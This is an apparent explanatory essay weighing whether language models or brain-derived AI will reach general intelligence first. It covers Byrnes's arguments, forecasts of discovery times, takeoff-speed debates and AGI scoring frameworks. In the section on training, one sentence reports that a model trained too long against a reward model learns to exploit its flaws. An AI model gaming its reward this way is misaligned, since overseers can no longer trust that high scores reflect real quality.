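# Will language models reach general intelligence before brain-derived AI? The argument from their head start

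## The argument and the two kinds of AI it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people can. Most companies trying to build it start from large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, and extend them with further training, software tools and memory aids. A smaller group of researchers expects AGI to come from some other learning method, possibly one that matches how the brain learns.

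A common reply to that smaller group is that language models have a head start. They already do a great deal of cognitive work and get better every few months. Anyone hoping to overtake them must find a new method, show that it works and scale it up while language models keep improving. The main critic of this reply is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guessed that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially everything. He thinks these people are preparing for the wrong kind of AI.

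### How developers build a language-model system

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and repeating this step produces a whole answer (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1/4 has an error of 2 bits, and one that gave it 1/2 has an error of 1 bit. Weights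 that capture grammar and chemistry predict better, so training favours them even though the procedure doesn't explicitly teach either subject.

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers use supervised fine-tuning to train it on examples of the answers they want. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to score highly. In August 2024 remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". It rewards answers that look good to raters, and a language model trained against it for too long learns to exploit its flaws. Karpathy added that nobody had convincingly shown full reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale.

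Within weeks OpenAI released o1, the first widely known "reasoning model", whose training relied on tasks where software can check the answer. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a program, a checker marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out long reasoning and learn to abandon an approach that is failing. PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025) attributes models' ability to plan, call tools such as a browser, and write code and check that it works to the stages after pretraining.

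The rest of the system is ordinary software, often called scaffolding. It passes the model's requests to a browser or a code interpreter, adds the results to the model's input, and runs the model again. Byrnes uses "LLM" for this entire class of systems, including images, later training, tools and scaffolding, so pointing out that today's systems are more than text predictors doesn't answer his argument.

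Such a system's knowledge is either in its weights or in its context window. The weights store what the model learned in training, and they do not change in normal use. The context window holds the text the model can currently read, such as the question, some documents and its own working so far. Its length is limited, and text that drops out has no further effect unless the software saved it in a file and loads it again. An assistant that spends a week on a company's accounts can leave itself notes, but its weights are the same on Friday as they were on Monday. Byrnes considers it a permanent handicap that these systems lack continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* disagreed and pointed to methods for quick weight updates that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026.

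People also disagree about how much each training stage contributes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* uses AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2016 analogy, in which text prediction is the bulk of a cake, supervised fine-tuning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry, but adds that reinforcement learning may now use much more computation for agents. Byrnes takes a similar view in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), arguing that a model learns something from every token of ordinary text but gets only one verdict at the end of a long attempt at a problem. On his rough figures, reinforcement learning on checkable answers could take half of all training computation and supply 0.01% of the information. By contrast, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major recent gains to ever larger amounts of reinforcement learning. *AI Safety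 Report 2026*, a heise online news story on that year's international scientific assessment, also reports that improvement has been shifting to the stages after pretraining.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Byrnes is asking where the ability as a whole came from, while Kourabi and Patel are asking where the latest additions come from. The quantity of information is also a poor guide to its importance. A commenter told Byrnes that the script for an entire reinforcement-learning method fits in about 500 lines of code, and Byrnes's own arithmetic illustrates the same point. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and a pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance is about 36%. Byrnes offers the example to show that reinforcement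 learning need not have created a new kind of solution, and he may be right about that, but such an increase is still a very large gain in the race to AGI.

### Brain-derived methods and other rivals

A brain-derived algorithm is a learning method that researchers take from the brain, or one that matches how the brain learns, and that is not a refinement of language models. Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for general intelligence built on such a method. He describes its core as reinforcement learning (someone who burns a hand on the stove learns not to touch it again) and planning (someone who foresees the burn puts on oven gloves first).

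A brain-like system would lack the kind of imitation that gives language models their head start. If a phrase regularly follows a certain context in the training text, a language model will produce the phrase in that context, because its predictions are its output. Byrnes observes that a person who hears a baffling remark says "huh?" rather than starting to repeat it. A brain-like system would therefore begin with almost nothing and improve from there, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes takes the human cortex as proof that a suitable algorithm exists, but grants that nobody yet knows how it works.

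This contrast partly explains why language models have a head start. Imitating human text gives them strong abilities quickly, but on Byrnes's account it also limits them to roughly what humans already know. A system that learns from scratch would look useless for most of its development. If he is right, the two approaches are closer than they look today. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that developers could add imitation to almost any new method and get useful results earlier. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would beat existing language models.

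Two better-known programmes also reject language models as the route to AGI, but they are not brain-derived in this strict sense. One is LeCun's. He invented the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left to build "world models" at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in first funding. A world model is a system meant to understand the physical world the way a child or an animal does. LeCun argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The child is his standard for what a machine should be able to learn, but AMI does not have to copy the brain circuits a child learns with.

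Richard Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning, but many people know him better for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay arguing that general methods that use growing computation win in the long run. Enthusiasts for large language models often cite it. On youngju.dev's (2026) reading, however, Sutton regards human text as a finite, second-hand source and thinks language models are still weak at producing new data by acting on the world. RDCO's *Richard Sutton on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026) lists the four parts of the agent he wants: policy, value, perception and world model. In standard usage, a policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, perception identifies the agent's situation, and a world model predicts what an action will lead to.

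Sutton's agent looks a lot like Byrnes's, since both learn from reward and plan ahead. But Sutton expects the missing ideas to come from the general theory of learning, while Byrnes expects them to come from the brain. A long record of failure in brain-inspired computing would therefore count against Byrnes's route but would be weak evidence about LeCun's or Sutton's. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, apparently Greenblatt again, said that even if AGI turned out very different from language models, he would not put most of the probability on the brain-like kind.

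### The four premises

Its defenders rarely write the head-start argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Coverage: language-model systems already handle most kinds of cognitive task.
2. Increments: what they still lack will come from further improvement of the same general kind.
3. Discovery: a challenger must still be discovered, validated and scaled up.
4. Moving target: language-model systems keep improving while that happens.

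Ability tests and performance in paid work are evidence of coverage, the share of tasks that a system can do. The results are uneven. Scientists whose assessment was described by heise online found that general-purpose systems can excel in complex settings and still fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Even if everyone agreed on coverage, they could still disagree about how far these systems are from general intelligence, because the last tenth of the tasks may be harder than all the others.

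The argument depends most on the increments premise, that language models can reach general intelligence through further "improvement of the same general kind." Measured rates of progress support this premise if they continue. Experiments on learning and novelty could undermine it by identifying something that more training does not supply. A long struggle to close the last gaps in language models' performance of real jobs could undermine it too. Studies of where past gains came from also matter, because if the field has repeatedly needed new ideas and incorporated them into language models, then "improvement of the same general kind" covers more than it seems to.

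The evidence for the premise about discovery is the record of brain-derived algorithms, earlier changes of method within AI, and the fate of late starters in other industries. A commenter on Byrnes's post defended the premise by arguing that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, so if language models failed, there would be no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. The premise is weaker when applied to the approach of LeCun, who has a company and a billion dollars, than to an algorithm nobody has written down.

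A challenger in a market faces a moving target, because it has to beat whatever the incumbent sells that year. In a race to AGI the target is fixed, but the incumbent's progress still hurts the challenger by shortening the time left and by drawing away money and attention. Byrnes concedes the second effect. He expects a new method to struggle to get attention until it can do things language models cannot, and he admits that they can do a lot. He also expects the method to need so little computing power and research time that the lack of money would hardly matter.

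Formal models of the race combine the premises to estimate which kind of AI will reach general intelligence first. The opinions of forecasters and investors are relevant to the conclusion as a whole.

### Does the road reach the goal?

In section 1.4.2 of *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes raises a version of the argument as an objection to his own view. The objection is that language models will have reached superintelligence "before any other paradigm can even put its shoes on". He replies briefly that he does not think language models will ever reach superintelligence, even with image and video data, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, scaffolding or anything else. If he is right, their lead does not matter. He declines to argue for this belief there, but he allows that he could be wrong and does not want to discourage anyone from planning for superintelligent language models.

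This rebuttal is only as strong as the reasons Byrnes gives elsewhere, and it concerns superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI. He also doubts that language models will do some things short of superintelligence. For example, he thinks they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A commenter objected that almost no person could pass such a test, and Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example of what AI could not yet do, not as a definition of AGI. Language models could still be the first to match people across ordinary work, while some other method is the first to go far beyond that level.

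Language-model agents might discover the new method themselves, which would make it harder to say which kind of AI reached AGI first. Byrnes expects them to help with the research much as search engines and programming libraries have, and adds that he would not much care if they did all of it, because his concern is what happens afterwards. But it matters a good deal to the question of which gets there first, because systems that could invent a new foundation for AI on their own would be doing some of the hardest cognitive work there is. Language models would then have reached AGI first or come very close.

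Byrnes has since changed how he puts his case. In an interview in early 2026, he said he used to predict that language models would plateau, but now thought "plateau" had never been the right word because it implies that they stop improving in every respect. He pointed out that even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now expects language models to always remain below people in certain respects, mainly in the open-ended building of new concepts on top of other new concepts, over months and years, with the results stored in the weights. He also granted that the models can probably do more than he would have guessed beforehand.

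With the revision, he can accept rapid progress on tests and in programming without giving up his conclusion, but the conclusion becomes harder to check. In a comment under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he repeated that there is a kind of "figuring things out" that language models will never manage, and admitted that he finds it tricky to turn this claim into concrete predictions. The chess comparison is also limited, because a chess engine improves at one game, whereas language models have improved at many kinds of work at once. Trailing on one axis blocks AGI only if human cognitive work depends on that axis.

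Not all defenders of language models claim certainty. The commenter who appears to be Greenblatt put the chance that language models "basically scaled to AGI" at about 65%, assuming AGI arrives before 2035, and could hardly imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He guessed 30% for superintelligence. Another commenter found it far-fetched that a new paradigm was needed, arguing that Elon Musk could not have built a billion-dollar company at age five either, and that he needed accumulated knowledge.

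The probability that language models reach AGI first equals the probability that they can reach it at all, multiplied by the probability that they arrive before every rival if they can. The head start affects only the second factor, but these people disagree about the first. Byrnes could set the second factor at 99% and keep his conclusion, because he puts the first near zero. Someone who gives language models a 65% chance of being first must give them at least a 65% chance of reaching AGI at all, and no head start, however long, can justify that estimate.

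Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* agrees with half of Byrnes's case. He thinks language models by themselves are hitting a wall, but expects that engineers will combine them with memory systems and clever scaffolding, and that the result will reach AGI before strictly brain-like AI does. Byrnes already counts such a combination as an "LLM", so the two disagree about whether it can work.

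## How long each side would need: models of the race

The head-start argument compares how long each side would need to reach AGI. For the incumbent, the language-model systems that now dominate AI, this is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress. If these systems were 40 points short of AGI on some scale and gained 8 points a year, they would need five years. For the challenger, brain-derived AI, it is the years until somebody discovers the new method plus the years it takes to validate it on serious problems and scale it up.

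The discovery time is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can measure progress towards an idea that hasn't been discovered yet. Some forecasters therefore look only at how long similar ideas took to discover in the past.

### Estimating the wait for a discovery

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated how long the missing advance would take, depending on how big it had to be. He was answering people who think that language models cannot become AGI and conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote, and he estimated nine more years for another advance as big, with a 25% chance of getting it within three. Modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was 16 years old by his dating, and he estimated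 16 more years for an advance of that size, with a 25% chance within five.

Alexander calls the rule behind these numbers Lindy's Law. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of it in 1993. Suppose the last comparable advance was t years ago and the next is w years away, so the whole gap lasts t + w years. If today is an ordinary moment in that gap, the share already behind us, t/(t + w), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within x years exactly when this share is at least t/(t + x), which has probability 1 − t/(t + x), or x/(t + x).

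The chance reaches one quarter at x = t/3, which is 3 years for the transformer and a little over 5 for deep learning. It reaches one half at x = t and three quarters only at x = 3t, so the estimate has a long tail. Anyone who accepts a 25% chance of a new deep learning within about five years must also accept a 25% chance that it takes more than 48 years.

Alexander thinks the rule underestimates the speed of progress. Discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, but fields also gain researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon speed up discovery as well.

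The rule itself is also open to doubt. The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that its derivation fails once the actual value of t is used. A person who knows only that a gap is in progress can treat every share as equally likely. Once that person learns how long the gap has lasted, the forecast depends on what they already believed about the length of such gaps, excluding any lengths shorter than the time elapsed. For example, a two-hour film that began 90 minutes ago has 30 minutes left, and the rule is irrelevant.

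Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that they had the same chance each year as every other major-league club gives 26%, and this calculation uses information that the rule does not. They did win in 2005, although that proves little by itself. Caves recommends the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

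Sevilla and Erdil derived the same formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), in a way that makes its assumptions easier to see. They treat advances as random events with a steady but unknown rate, and their starting belief about that rate doesn't depend on whether time is counted in days or years. After S advances in T years, the chance of none in the next x years is (1 + x/T)⁻ˢ. With S = 1 and T = t, the chance of at least one is x/(t + x), as before.

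However, that single advance is an invented "virtual success", which Sevilla and Erdil add because the formula would otherwise give an absurd answer. The last real advance only marks where the counting starts, so it carries no information about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil warn that adding a virtual success makes very slow rates look unlikely, so the rule performs badly where there is good reason to expect a long wait. Decades of unsuccessful work on how the cortex learns are such a reason.

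Their formula can also cover a longer period. If we start counting in 1967, the date Alexander gives for the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers), and treat deep learning and the transformer as two advances of the same kind, then S = 2 and T = 59. The chance of another such advance is then 9% within three years and 25% within nine, compared with Alexander's 25% and 50%. His chances are higher because they are based only on the short period since 2017.

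### Why the choice of t is arbitrary

A forecaster using the rule has to judge which past advance is comparable. Alexander's list also includes the reasoning methods of 2024. For someone who thinks AGI needs only another step of that size, t is 2, and there is a 25% chance of AGI within eight months. Alexander reads LeCun as looking for something new within deep learning, which suggests a t of 9. He reads the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, so the last comparable advance might be the multi-layer perceptron, which would make t about 60.

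Davidson (2021) met the same difficulty in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which used a related method to forecast AGI itself. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. These choices included when to start the clock and whether to measure the search in years, researcher-years or computation.

The size of an advance is also an imperfect guide to what it will do. Deep learning and the transformer were both very large advances, and neither immediately produced AGI. The next advance of that size might not either, or it might improve language models rather than produce a challenger to them. The rule estimates the chance of an equally important advance, so the chance of a successful challenger must be lower.

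### A worked example

Suppose language models need L years to reach AGI, and a challenger needs s years after its discovery to be validated and scaled. The challenger wins if somebody discovers it within L − s years. By the waiting-time rule, the probability of that is (L − s)/(t + L − s).

With t = 16 and s = 2, the challenger has a 3/19 (16%) chance of winning if language models need 5 years, because the discovery must come within the first 3. If language models need 15 years, the chance is 13/29 (45%). The table gives the challenger's chances for other values of t, also with two years for scaling.

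| Years since the last comparable advance (t) | Language models need 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 59% | 76% |
| 16 | 16% | 45% | 64% |
| 60 | 5% | 18% | 32% |

If language models never reach general intelligence, their head start doesn't matter. Brain-derived AI could take a century and still get there first, provided that someone eventually develops it.

Most people are unsure whether language models can reach general intelligence, and this doubt has a large effect on the result. Someone might give them a 50% chance of arriving in 5 years and a 50% chance of never arriving. With t = 16, the challenger then wins 58% of the time. Raising t to 60 only lowers this to 52%, while keeping t at 16 and cutting the chance of "never" to 20% lowers it to 33%. How soon new ideas turn up therefore matters much less than whether language models can reach general intelligence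 at all.

The time needed for scaling matters mainly in a short race. With t = 16 and language models 5 years away, the challenger's chance is 24% if scaling takes no time and zero if it takes five years. With language models 15 years away, the same change lowers it only from 48% to 38%. Alexander expects scaling to be quick. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up to large scale, and the leading companies now have the hardware to train a network the size of a human brain.

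Byrnes's dates don't fit this model well. In *Foom & Doom 1*, written in 2025, he tends to put superintelligence "probably 5 to 25 years" away, and he doubts that anyone will find the new method and build superintelligence with it in under five. If language models could reach AGI by 2030, they would probably beat brain-derived AI on his estimate. He expects brain-derived AI to get there first because he thinks language models will never reach AGI.

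### Byrnes's case for a short catch-up

Byrnes expects the last stage of developing brain-derived AI to be extremely fast. He measures it from when the new method first does something so impressive that people see it as a path to AGI. From that point, he guesses that reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run would produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence, perhaps in the same week. He contrasts his research estimate with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

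Byrnes's estimate for computing power is just as low. He thinks one gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would put the new method at around 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and to get from a random start to adult human ability in about two weeks. He bases these figures on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend them in that post. A commenter used a rough figure of 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime, about 15 times Byrnes's number, and priced it at about $200,000. Many laboratories and small companies could afford the training run at either figure.

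Several arguments support the estimate of research effort. The design of the human brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people used the same kind of brain to survive on the savannah and later to invent farming and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers could implement quickly once they understood it. They could also consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers if they got stuck on a detail.

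He also draws an analogy to AlphaZero, arguing that it takes a great deal of work to bring such a program to the level of a skilled human but very little more to make it strongly superhuman. By this analogy, a system that has worked out human-level understanding for itself, without imitation, can keep improving in the same way.

Greenblatt drew a less dramatic conclusion from the numbers for Go. One version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from roughly the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours of training. But he estimated that the climb from a skilled amateur to a strongly superhuman player takes 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects slower returns around the level of top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held throughout, the same climb would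 take nearly 40,000 times more computation. He also pointed out that the field spent many years getting Go and chess programs through the human range, and that imitating human games helped them. The game record is therefore good evidence that a finished method can improve quickly within one training run, but poor evidence that researchers will need only a few person-years to finish the method.

### Would weaker versions come first?

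The main objection to Byrnes's picture predates his post. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, argues that AGI will arrive gradually. He reasons that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody should build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already be valuable enough to transform the economy. He adds that if a project to train a world-changing system can raise a given sum, half that sum would have been worth spending six months earlier on a weaker system, for the profits it would bring in the meantime.

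In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden jump, accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would be proportionally useful. He argued that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. In a nuclear pile, if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001 more, the reaction grows without limit. Chimpanzees share most of our brain machinery but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano had already responded to the chimpanzee example in his essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers constantly optimise AI for it, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily.

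Later in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that small ideas rarely have a large effect without a lot of further work, and that they become rarer still as more people search a field. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives him some support: it estimates a low base rate for large technological jumps, before considering reasons why AGI might be an exception. Byrnes concedes that such jumps are rare where the potential profit is extreme, but offers counterexamples that include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Christiano himself gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

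Greenblatt applied the gradual view to brain-like AGI. He expects researchers to first have an inefficient version of the new method that works only on a very large computing cluster. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody should be able to use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Byrnes's own figures make this plausible. If the finished method needs a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, a version a thousand times less efficient would need as much as GPT-4 did, and several companies can afford that.

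Byrnes replies that the new method would improve slowly only if some obstacle allowed striking early results but still blocked superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of such an obstacle. He argues that anything that would stop a brain-like system from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from using language or doing intellectual work that language models can't do, so it would not yet look impressive.

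His critics have suggested two candidates. Greenblatt proposed efficiency. A system might match top experts while using a thousand times more computation than a brain, and closing that gap could take years. Another commenter imagined that the brain relies on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution improves things in small steps, so each innovation should be useful without the rest, and researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive or no more capable than an unskilled worker. A third commenter answered that engineers don't have to follow evolution's order, and that if they copied a steam engine part by part, it might do nothing until they added the last piece.

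People who expect slow gains often point to the long series of improvements that have made language models cheaper to train. Byrnes replied in July 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He considers the usual account of these improvements somewhat misleading, and argues that where it is true, it reflects language models' particular dependence on data and computation, so it would not carry over to brain-like AGI.

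This answers only part of the objection. Nobody knows whether a first working version of the cortex's algorithm would be efficient, and early versions of new technologies seldom are. Byrnes also defines "impressive" by comparison with what language models can do, so every improvement in language models raises the level a challenger must reach before he starts counting. A challenger could spend ten years improving below that level and still have a two-year catch-up by his definition, even though those ten years count in the race. His estimate, if correct, shows how little warning there would be, but it is little help in predicting which side would win.

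### Why the two times depend on each other

The worked example assumes the challenger's search goes at the same pace whatever happens to language models. In reality, each side affects the other, and language models can speed up the search for their own successor. If systems 5 years from AGI could double the pace of that search, three years of searching would count as six. In the example with t = 16, the challenger's chance would then rise from 16% to 27%.

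Money and attention have the opposite effect. Alexander expects leading companies to avoid risky new methods while larger language models keep improving results, and to try whatever alternatives are available if progress stops. If the boom halved the effort going into alternatives, the challenger's chance would fall from 16% to 9%. If language models visibly stalled and took 15 years, and this freed enough people and hardware to double the effort on alternatives, the challenger's chance would rise from 45% to 62%. A forecaster who treats the two sides' progress as independent will therefore underrate language models when they are succeeding and the challenger when they stall.

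Both sides also benefit from cheaper computing. The commenter who priced a lifetime's worth of computation at $200,000 expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which would let far more researchers experiment at the scale of a human brain. Large companies could use the cheaper chips to train bigger language models. If those models fell short of general intelligence, people with better ideas could still use the data centres built for them.

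A failure of language models would also be evidence about how hard AGI is. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method soon after such a failure. The commenter who had made the point about computing costs largely agreed, and put the chance of AGI within a decade of the failure at around 20%. The waiting-time rule gives 20% in ten years when t is 40, even with no time allowed for scaling. The commenter's estimate is much more cautious than Alexander's figures, although the same commenter had been arguing that AGI could come fairly soon without language models.

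## Ability tests and the attempt to score the remaining distance

Forecasting how long language models will take to reach AGI first requires an estimate of the remaining distance. Scoring that distance requires a list of abilities, a human standard for each one and a rule for combining the results. Researchers have made these choices differently, and their estimates for systems of roughly the same date range from a quarter of the way to AGI to all the way there.

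### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) produced the best-known score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This is narrower than the full range of cognitive work people can do, because it leaves out specialised know-how such as a surgeon's or a tax lawyer's.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human cognition behind most modern IQ tests. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, a shared memory ability may explain it. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks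 and colleagues gave ten broad abilities 10 points each, for a total of 100, and divided those points among narrower skills.

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
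| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what came up yesterday or last week | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
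| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, because developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the framework describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may score it differently.

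The total score rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, and all of the gain came from seven of the ten abilities. Scores for speed and the two kinds of long-term memory did not change, and these three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 was missing. If later models had perfected only the other seven, they would have scored 77%.

Researchers call this pattern, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, a jagged profile. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not remember a grocery list from one day to the next. The score reflects only the shortfalls, because each ability stops earning points at the human standard. A model trained on more law and medicine than anyone alive has read still gets at most 10 points for knowledge.

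Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can mask its weaknesses through workarounds they call "capability contortions". Developers make up for a model's lack of long-term storage by putting all the relevant material, such as an entire codebase, into a very long context window. This is expensive, and it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also connect the model to a search engine because its recall of facts is unreliable. Search can supply the facts, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own past work.

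### How much one zero should count

Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. They acknowledge that a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term storage would score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) incorporates this objection into its scoring method. Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes it 0. If the missing ability improves from 0 to 10, the arithmetic mean rises from 81 to 82, and the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 72.

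Both are special cases of one formula, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weakness more severely still. Fourati averaged the result over all values of p from −1 to 1 and got 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.)

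This stricter score is also partly arbitrary. GPT-5's geometric mean should be exactly 0, but Fourati reports 16% because the formula replaces every zero with one in a million, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. Replacing zeros with one in a thousand would give 31%, and no memory test can show which replacement is right. Fourati supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18%, depending on the version, on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on two unrelated scales can agree by chance.

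The choice of average changes the apparent date of AGI by years. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the simple score rose about 12 points a year and would reach 100% in early 2029 if that rate continued. Fourati's score rose about 7 points a year and would reach 100% in 2036. Neither projection is a serious forecast, since each rests on two models.

The strict score would also probably not rise in a straight line. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's results with its long-term memory storage score raised from 0 to 30% and everything else unchanged. The simple average rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. The strict method therefore puts GPT-5 further from AGI, but it also implies that one improvement would cover much of the distance. A defender of the head-start argument can accept the lower score and still expect language models to reach AGI soon, if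 that improvement is feasible.

### Newer ability profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes another list of ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The list has a separate entry for learning but none for mathematics.

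They would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of those people the system beats on each ability. One milestone they describe is scoring above the human median on all ten abilities, which few people could do. If the abilities were independent, one person in 1,024 would manage it. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would. A second milestone, the 99th percentile on every ability, is far higher, so the remaining distance to "human level" depends greatly on which milestone is meant.

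Burnell and colleagues profiled three hypothetical systems and no real ones because they consider existing tests inadequate. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced that the company was offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Byrnes's doubts about language models mainly concern learning, so the available tests are weak on the ability most in dispute.

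The two frameworks also differ about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its tools attached, while Hendrycks and colleagues think some of those tools hide missing abilities. A model that saves notes to a file might therefore earn memory points under the first framework but not the second. In a race to AGI, a workaround is as good as a real ability if it does the same job. Notes are enough for remembering a grocery list, but they may not be enough for getting better at a trade.

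*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent source for profiles of real systems. The researchers gave six systems from Google and OpenAI 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models had first rated how heavily each question draws on 18 capabilities, from 0 (not at all) to 5. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed, merged the rest into eight groups, and estimated the ability levels that best explain each system's right and wrong answers.

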